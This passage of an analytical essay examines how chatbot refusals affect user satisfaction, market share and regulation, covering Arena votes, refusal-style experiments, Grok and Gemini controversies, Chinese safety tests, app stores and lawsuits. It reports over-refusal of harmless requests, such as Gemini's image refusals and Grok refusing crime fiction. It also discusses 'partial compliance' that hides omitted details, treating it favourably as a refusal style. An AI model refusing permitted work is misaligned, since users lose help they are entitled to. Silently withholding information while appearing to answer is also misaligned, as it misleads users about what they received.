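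Over-refusals did especially badly. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Even when the filter detected a request for help with something illegal, the refusal won only 15% of the time, which is not very surprising because the voter had written the request.

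Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test chatbots, and some want to find their limits. They also see two replies side by side, so a refusal looks needless when the other model has just answered. Someone using ChatGPT sees one reply and may not know that another chatbot would have helped. The 4% figure therefore probably overstates how much refusals put people off in everyday use.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect people's choice of model. Proprietary models refused more often than freely available ones, but they gave better replies and had larger market shares. Because the proprietary models were stricter, weaker freely available models could compete for people with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that applying the same moderation policy to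 every model could increase the proprietary models' lead. These market shares measure choices on a testing site, not sales, but they suggest that refusals lose a company some business and that a company with a better model can withstand the loss.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

People give up nothing by voting, so it's useful to know what they do after a refusal. Comparing conversations with and without refusals is misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got around this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. The same model, given the same prompt, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so chance partly decides who gets an answer, much as in a randomised experiment. In one set of logs, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 began with an identical request for a cartoon episode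 in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Kireyev wanted to estimate the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that received one:

τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1].

Here *T* = 1 means the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. *Y* is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not. *Y*(1) is the value of *Y* if the chatbot refuses, and *Y*(0) is its value in the same conversation if the chatbot answers. Nobody can observe both, so the method predicts the missing one from conversations with similar prompts. It measures similarity using a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning and a score for how risky the prompt is.

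Each conversation with a refusal contributes (*Y* − *m*)/*p* to the estimate, where *m* is the predicted chance that the user would have continued after an answer and *p* is the share of all conversations with refusals. The user left after one of the nine refused requests for the cartoon, so *Y* = 0. With *m* = 0.293 and *p* = 0.163, that conversation contributes −1.80.

The method corrects errors in its predictions using the conversations in which the model answered. Each of these contributes −[*e*/(1 − *e*)] × (*Y* − *m*)/*p*, where *e* is the chance that the model would refuse such a prompt. The user who got the cartoon episode also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing, so that conversation contributes +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4 is −0.134, so a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

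Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, the drop was 21 points in a simple comparison but only 3 after adjustment, which could have been due to chance.

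The largest loss after a refusal, 17.4 points, was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The loss fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. It also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, the loss was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample made up entirely of risky prompts. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users with risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

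Sending another message is an imperfect measure of loyalty. A user who abandons the conversation and pastes the same prompt into a new one counts as having left, and many users in these logs resubmitted their prompts. Other users stop because the answer was all they needed. Kireyev did not measure cancelled accounts, and both collections came from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The method could also miss some feature of a prompt that affects both the model's reply and whether the user continues.

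Ethical refusals probably reduced use of a general assistant only slightly. They made up 2.7% of the replies in Pasch's data. If each had reduced the chance of another message by 17.4 percentage points, the largest drop Kireyev found, the average drop over all conversations would have been about half a point. The two figures come from different sites, so this is only a rough estimate, but it helps to explain how ChatGPT could grow so quickly while refusing some requests. The drop would be much larger for a role-play app whose users often ask for things the model refuses.

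Companies seem willing to accept this downside. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that companies consistently moderate their consumer websites more strictly than the interfaces they sell to developers. ChatGPT users may therefore have encountered more refusals than WildChat users, who used OpenAI's models through a separate website.

### Softer refusals

The wording of a refusal can make it less annoying. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier research showing that users generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and offer alternatives. Longer ethical refusals also won more often in Chatbot Arena votes, which is consistent with that preference.

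Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested several styles on 480 American participants, who rated 3,840 replies in all. Before each exchange, participants read a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want jokes to turn against particular groups. The chatbot gave some participants full answers when their motive was harmless and refused when it was malicious, and did the opposite for the others. There were four kinds of refusal:

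- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information and left out the details without admitting it.

Participants preferred full answers whatever motive they were assigned. Direct refusals did most to lower ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Participants given a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than those given a harmless one, so a chatbot that refuses only malicious users will still annoy them.

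Partial compliance may have done well partly because participants, who were playing a role and had no real use for the details, did not notice what was missing. Somebody who needed the information would eventually find the gap, and might resent the vagueness more than an honest refusal. Still, the result suggests that companies could have avoided some of the dissatisfaction that refusals caused. Zheng and colleagues found that nine current models seldom used partial compliance, and that the reward models they tested often ranked it last. The method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which judges the reply instead of the request, moves toward what these participants preferred.

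### Refusals and invented answers

People may even prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American participants prepared answers to 18 factual questions. One group saw nine correct answers and nine invented ones. In the other four groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers, with or without a short explanation that the system had found too little or conflicting information. These refusals were about lack of knowledge, not harm.

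Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The differences that Nahar and colleagues report imply averages of about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for invented ones and 1.4 for refusals, even though participants recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. When there were two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still far below the score for invented answers. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

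However, this dissatisfaction did not extend to participants' views of the system as a whole. At the end, they rated it on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly, even though one chatbot never refused and others refused more than a fifth of the questions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that never refused. Refusals did not increase trust either, since participants did not rate answers as more accurate when the system sometimes declined to answer.

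This is the best evidence that people tolerate refusals but are not attracted by them. But each group had only about 120 people, who spent about 17 minutes on questions they had not chosen. Refusals on moral grounds may also harm a chatbot's reputation more than admissions of ignorance do, as happened in Chatbot Arena.

### People who see someone else's conversation

All these studies measured the reactions of the person who asked the question. None showed an offensive reply to a parent, an employer or a newspaper reader and measured whether that person would trust the chatbot, keep using it or pay for it. Zheng and colleagues did measure how disturbed people felt, but they screened every reply for harmful content, including the full answers to malicious requests, so their results don't show how people react to harmful replies. In Pasch's and Kireyev's data, an answer that pleased the user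 counts as a success even if it would have horrified other people.

Harmlessness training could have a large benefit that does not appear in any of these figures. For example, an employee might ask an office chatbot for a joke about a colleague's religion. The employee would be irritated by a refusal and might like the joke, but if the colleague saw it and complained, the employer might cancel a contract that covers a thousand people. Chatbot Arena would record only the employee's vote.

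Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and colleagues reported in 2024 that people reacted badly to risky or unhelpful chatbot replies about mental health crises, and warned that such replies threatened companies' reputations. But people may react differently to insults than to dangerous advice, and an evasive refusal can also be unhelpful in a crisis. A direct test of whether offensive replies put people off subscribing would show some potential customers a report of an offensive reply and others a neutral report, then offer both groups a subscription.

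### Complaints from Grok's subscribers

How people spend their own money is a useful check on laboratory studies. In *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) published complaints about Grok that people had sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them to Gizmodo.

Many complaints were about difficulty canceling a subscription or new limits on use. A class action filed against xAI in June 2026, which the consumer group Truth in Advertising lists as pending, makes similar allegations about cancellation. These subscribers had reasons to leave that were unrelated to moderation.

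Others did object to tighter moderation. A Minnesota subscriber on a $30 three-month offer wrote in May 2026 that Grok was blocking nearly every video request, though the same images and prompts had worked a few weeks earlier. A New Jersey user said that Grok refused to write a fictional kidnapping and lectured them on morality. That looks like an over-refusal, since crime is an ordinary subject for fiction. A Texas user wanted to make entirely uncensored deepfakes, a much less sympathetic complaint. Some people complained of too little moderation, citing racial bias and disturbing images they hadn't requested.

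One complainant wrote that a bank had given a full refund because there had been "a mass cancellation". This second-hand remark doesn't establish how many people cancelled or whether moderation was the reason.

Complaints of this kind overrepresent people who resent restrictions. Grok's subscribers had chosen a chatbot known for weak restraints, and some had paid for features that xAI then limited. People who avoided Grok because of its reputation had no subscription to complain about. Because the FTC deals with unfair and deceptive business practices, people who complain to it also have a reason to describe stricter moderation as a broken promise. Novak could not verify the individual complaints because the agency had removed identifying details.

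In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* urged the FTC and others to act against xAI over sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. A few months later, Grok subscribers complained to the FTC that the chatbot had become too strict. xAI could not satisfy both groups. OpenAI had an easier task in 2022 because ChatGPT refused some requests from the start, so its users had no less restricted version to miss.

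### Gemini's images of people

A chatbot's restraint can also offend people who never asked for anything improper. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people. Users soon found that it showed racially varied people even where this was historically inaccurate, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google turned off the generation of images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after introducing it.

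Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for a picture of a footballer would not always get the same type of person, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google had been trying to avoid the stereotypes and offensive pictures that earlier image generators had produced. This aim is broader than refusing harmful requests, but the second fault was over-refusal.

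Sundar Pichai told Google's staff that the results were unacceptable. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4% the next Monday. Google did not begin to restore images of people until late August, about six months later, and at first only for paying customers. Microsoft had taken less time to relax most of its limits on Bing. Badly designed restraints can evidently cause the kind of scandal they were meant to prevent.

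It is hard to tell from the public reaction what users wanted. People shared the most absurd pictures, and many who did were already critics of Google's politics. Some may never have used Gemini. The fall in the share price reflects investors' fears on one day, including doubts about whether Google could compete in AI at all. Users could also still ask Gemini for text, which Google did not suspend. By May 2025, the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users.

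## Requirements of app stores, customers, courts and governments

A chatbot's maker doesn't only have to satisfy users. Apple and Google decide which apps appear in their stores, business customers set conditions in contracts, and courts and governments can force a product off the market. OpenAI faced few of these obstacles when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It needed no app store's approval because it released ChatGPT on its own website, and no American law written for AI specified what chatbots had to refuse. Most of the relevant rules came later, so they can't explain the launch. They are better evidence of what a chatbot needs to stay on the market today, and of whether its maker must use harmlessness training or can use a filter instead.

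### China's safety tests

China has the strictest conditions. Five days before ChatGPT's launch, the authorities issued rules for AI-generated text, images and sound, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers had to check what users typed and what the system produced, either by hand or with software such as a filter. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, regulators published a stricter draft that would have required companies to filter out prohibited content and also retrain the model within three months so that it didn't produce the same thing again.

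The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023 without that deadline. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the problem with measures such as "model optimization training". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt companies that don't offer their models to the public. Baidu had been testing its chatbot Ernie Bot since March and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities approved it.

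The prohibited content includes ethnic hatred, obscenity and discrimination, which harmlessness training elsewhere is also meant to prevent. It also includes incitement to overturn the socialist system and anything that harms the nation's image.

Regulators published detailed technical requirements in February 2024. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it. An annex describes how to test a service.

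| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
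| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Filtering replies can't help a company pass the first test, because the standard defines the model's answers as its direct output, before any other processing. Assessors also expect the training records to show that the company optimised the model for safety, and the standard lists further training on safety examples as one way to do this. A company might reach 90% by other means, such as very clean training data, but these requirements come close to making harmlessness training compulsory.

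They also require providers to use filters, such as keywords, classifiers or similar tools, to detect prohibited messages from users, and to suspend service to people who keep sending them. A filter would also help a model that only just reaches the 90% pass mark, since it could give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risky questions. A filter as good as the best one Xu and colleagues tested on BlenderBot, which cut failures eightfold, would reduce that to about 12.

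A service can also fail by refusing too many questions. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, as well as gender, age and health. Microsoft's Zo, which shut down whenever someone mentioned Muslims, would probably have failed a test like this.

Because assessors test only a sample, a borderline model can pass by luck. If a model would refuse 93% of the questions it should refuse, it has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. Companies can also prepare for the test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that coach them. Coaching may raise a model's score without improving its answers to questions the company didn't prepare for.

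It isn't clear how strictly the authorities apply the standard. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, explains that such standards are officially recommendations but become obligations in practice when regulators rely on them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the tests were demanding even before 2025. The Decoder quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said the tests took months of trial and error, and reports that the 5% limit on refusals already applied.

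ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* concludes that registered chatbots probably combine training with keyword filters. One developer, quoted in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, said companies were adding a layer that replaced answers in real time because the model's text was so hard to control. There is also direct evidence of restraint inside the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 avoids political questions in several languages and that models trained on its output do too, which a filter on the company's servers could not cause. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found more of the sensitive keywords in the reasoning on nearly all of them.

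The training that made ChatGPT acceptable to Americans would not have satisfied China's rules. Eulerpool reports that a laboratory at Fudan University tested models on difficult questions about socialist values. A model from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, complied 66.4% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 7.1%. The Chinese government does make a form of harmlessness training a condition of market entry, but much of what it requires is political obedience. XiaoIce found a mass market in China without such training, years before the government imposed this condition.

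### Apple's and Google's rules

Apple's *App Store Review Guidelines* had sections on objectionable content and pornography by 2014, so a company launching an iPhone chatbot in 2022 had to satisfy them. OpenAI avoided these rules by launching ChatGPT on the web, and didn't release an iPhone app until May 2023.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* currently prohibit discriminatory or mean-spirited content, encouragement of violence and overtly sexual material. A chatbot that behaved like Tay would break these rules. Since January 2024, the guidelines have also required chatbots that an app offers as separate software to have ways to filter objectionable material, report it and block abusive users. They don't require any particular training.

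In March 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported Apple's first known dispute over a chatbot feature. Apple had held up an update to the email app BlueMail, which used OpenAI's technology to help write messages. It was worried that the feature might produce content unsuitable for children, and asked the developer to filter the content or restrict the app to people aged 17 and over. Apple approved the update after the developer assured it that the feature had content moderation. A filter was enough for Apple, although OpenAI had probably also given the underlying model some harmlessness training.

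Google announced its first policy specifically on generative AI on 25 October 2023, almost 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report* (2023). Google's *AI-Generated Content* requires apps to prevent prohibited content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. Google tells developers to use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. In guidance for developers, Google (2024) warned that it could reject or remove apps that broke the policy.

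In January 2026, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their stores, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Apple replied privately on 30 January that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected xAI's first changes as inadequate. After another round of changes, it decided that X had mostly fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. It later approved a further version, and Grok never left the store, as MacTech (2026) complained.

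Google also kept Grok in its app store. *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules* points out that Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people and, since 2023, sexual deepfakes made without consent. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), said the two stores still offered dozens of apps for making such images.

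ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) records that Apple tightened its rules on 9 June 2026. According to Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products, developers must now remove user-generated content that breaks the rules. If Apple finds such content itself, it asks the developer for a plan to prevent more and can take the app down until the developer makes real improvements.

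These cases support a weak form of step 2, the claim that offensive output would have prevented a chatbot's release or ended it. An app store can hold up an update and force a powerful company to change its product, but it may leave the app on sale in the meantime. Neither Apple nor Google publicly threatened action against Grok over its anti-Semitic posts in July 2025, which resembled Tay's offensive posts much more than the images did. They might be less patient with a small developer than they were with Elon Musk.

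### Italy's orders of 2023

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to stop a well-known chatbot, and it did so twice within two months.

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its main concern was that Replika put children at risk. The app asked for a name, email address and gender but did not check users' ages, and it sometimes gave sexual replies unsuitable for minors. The authority also worried about emotionally fragile adults. Its legal grounds were that the company had not properly explained how it used people's data and had no valid basis for processing children's data, since children can't enter into such a contract. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million.

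The authority issued its order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and that ChatGPT produced false information about individuals. It also noted that ChatGPT had no age checks, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, and that children could receive unsuitable answers. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, giving people a way to object and asking new users for their age. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

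Both cases therefore involved harmful replies, but better refusals would not have resolved either. ChatGPT already had harmlessness training when it lost access to a large European market for a month, and it regained access through paperwork and an age check.

Other governments have acted over what a chatbot wrote or drew. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because of sexualised images it had generated, and restored it within weeks. The Turkish order is the closest parallel to what might have happened to an unrestrained ChatGPT, since it concerned insulting text, but it left the chatbot running.

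### Companion chatbots and sexual images

Recent laws on chatbots mostly deal with harms that researchers were not measuring in 2022. A New York law in force since 5 November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that the chatbot isn't human. A similar California law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure to prevent their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the companies know are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

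Neither law specifies how companies should restrain the model. A classifier that detects a user in distress and displays a helpline number could meet part of the requirement without changing the chatbot. A timer can issue the reminders.

China went further with rules issued on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the earlier draft as a significant move beyond controlling content to addressing addiction and other psychological harms. The final rules apply to chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction but exempt work assistants and question-answering services, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A provider may not offer a virtual partner or family member to anyone under 18. It must step in when a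 user seems likely to attempt suicide, and notify that person's guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

The Chinese rules also prohibit chatbots from flattering users excessively or making them emotionally dependent. A toxicity filter would be useless here, because a message begging a lonely user to keep talking may contain no offensive words. Training might help, but a company would have to teach the chatbot when warmth becomes manipulation, which is quite different from teaching it to refuse to tell a racist joke. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, argues that the United States should learn from this approach, and calls existing state laws fragmented and too focused on children and suicide.

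The European Union has chosen a narrower target, banning "nudification" apps (which make fake nude images of real people) and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 added the ban to the EU's AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She argued that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had designed its product without proper protection for children. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several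 others.

By then Character.AI had made a much larger change than any court had ordered. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. The ban took full effect on 25 November and still allowed the company to keep its adult users. Character.AI had already added filters and a separate model for teenagers, so it seems to have decided that neither was enough for that group.

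OpenAI faced a similar case in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued the company in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had discussed methods of suicide with him. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing had ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. It introduced parental controls in September.

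If the complaint is accurate, both kinds of restraint failed. The trained model stopped behaving as its makers intended, and the filter detected the danger but triggered no response. Evaluating step 3, the claim that no substitute for harmlessness training would have sufficed, therefore takes more than comparing training with filters, because a filter protects people only if someone decides what should happen when it detects a problem.

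Courts have been more lenient about false statements in text. In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a libel claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and to its warnings that the chatbot could be wrong. Such warnings are among the easiest restraints for a company to add.

### The cases over Grok

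American officials began by writing to xAI. On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the sexualised images, in a letter published in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A large bipartisan group of attorneys general also wrote to the company. Their demands, listed in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, included making Grok "no longer capable" of producing intimate images without consent. Read literally, this means changing the model, since a filter leaves the ability in place. But a filter that reliably stopped such images from reaching anyone would have much the same effect for the public.

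The lawsuits that followed rely largely on consumer protection law, so what a company promised about its product matters. GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reports that Baltimore accused xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for ordinary people. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general claimed that the companies had removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". xAI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

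New Mexico filed its case on 1 December 2026 in a state court in Santa Fe County. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), which summarises the announcement by the state's Department of Justice, the state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of adults and children in New Mexico without their knowledge, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies about the danger. The state also objects that xAI advertised "spicy" content that was prohibited on other AI models. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) also lists SpaceX as a defendant.

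New Mexico is seeking a permanent ban on the practices, the companies' profits from them, and $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100 images as 100 violations, the penalty would be $500,000, which is trivial for companies of this size. The ban, the claim on profits or a different way of counting violations could matter much more. None of these allegations has been proved, and the suits came too late to affect Grok's early growth.

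Virginia's claim also conflicts with the view that harmlessness training attracts customers. If the attorney general is right, xAI removed safeguards because it expected to gain users, and the law had to provide a deterrent that the market did not. That would fit Nielsen's point that markets provide safety poorly when the harm falls on other people.

### What business and government buyers ask for

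Business customers have a reason to care about toxicity, since a chatbot that answers their customers speaks for them. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off the AI part of its customer service chatbot after a frustrated customer in Britain got it to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed a system update. This is a rare case of a company quickly disabling a chatbot over offensive text, even though the user had provoked it and nobody was hurt. It supports the narrower version of the claim, about companies with a reputation to protect. But DPD did not announce that it was changing suppliers, so the incident doesn't show that an AI company lost a sale over offensive output.

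Public evidence of lost sales is scarce, partly because companies keep their contracts confidential. The clearest example is the US General Services Administration's two-month delay in buying Grok after its anti-Semitic posts. Surveys suggest that businesses have more trouble with errors. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, nearly a third of respondents said that inaccurate AI output had caused their organisations problems, more than named any other risk. This doesn't mean they would tolerate abusive output, since most were using models that already had harmlessness training and would have seen little of it.

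Suppliers also set conditions for their customers. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, it filters hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default, and customers need its approval to turn the filters off completely. Microsoft therefore does not rely only on the models' training to refuse harmful requests, even for paying businesses. The filters also let a hospital or a crime publisher ask for different limits without a new model, which would be harder if training alone set the limits.

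In its own purchasing rules, the US government has concentrated instead on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet both standards. Its examples of what to avoid include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Google's Gemini, and one that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other groups. Agencies must write these principles into new contracts, and a vendor that breaks them can be made to pay for removing its model. Vendors have considerable freedom in how they comply, and can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the written instructions they give the model.
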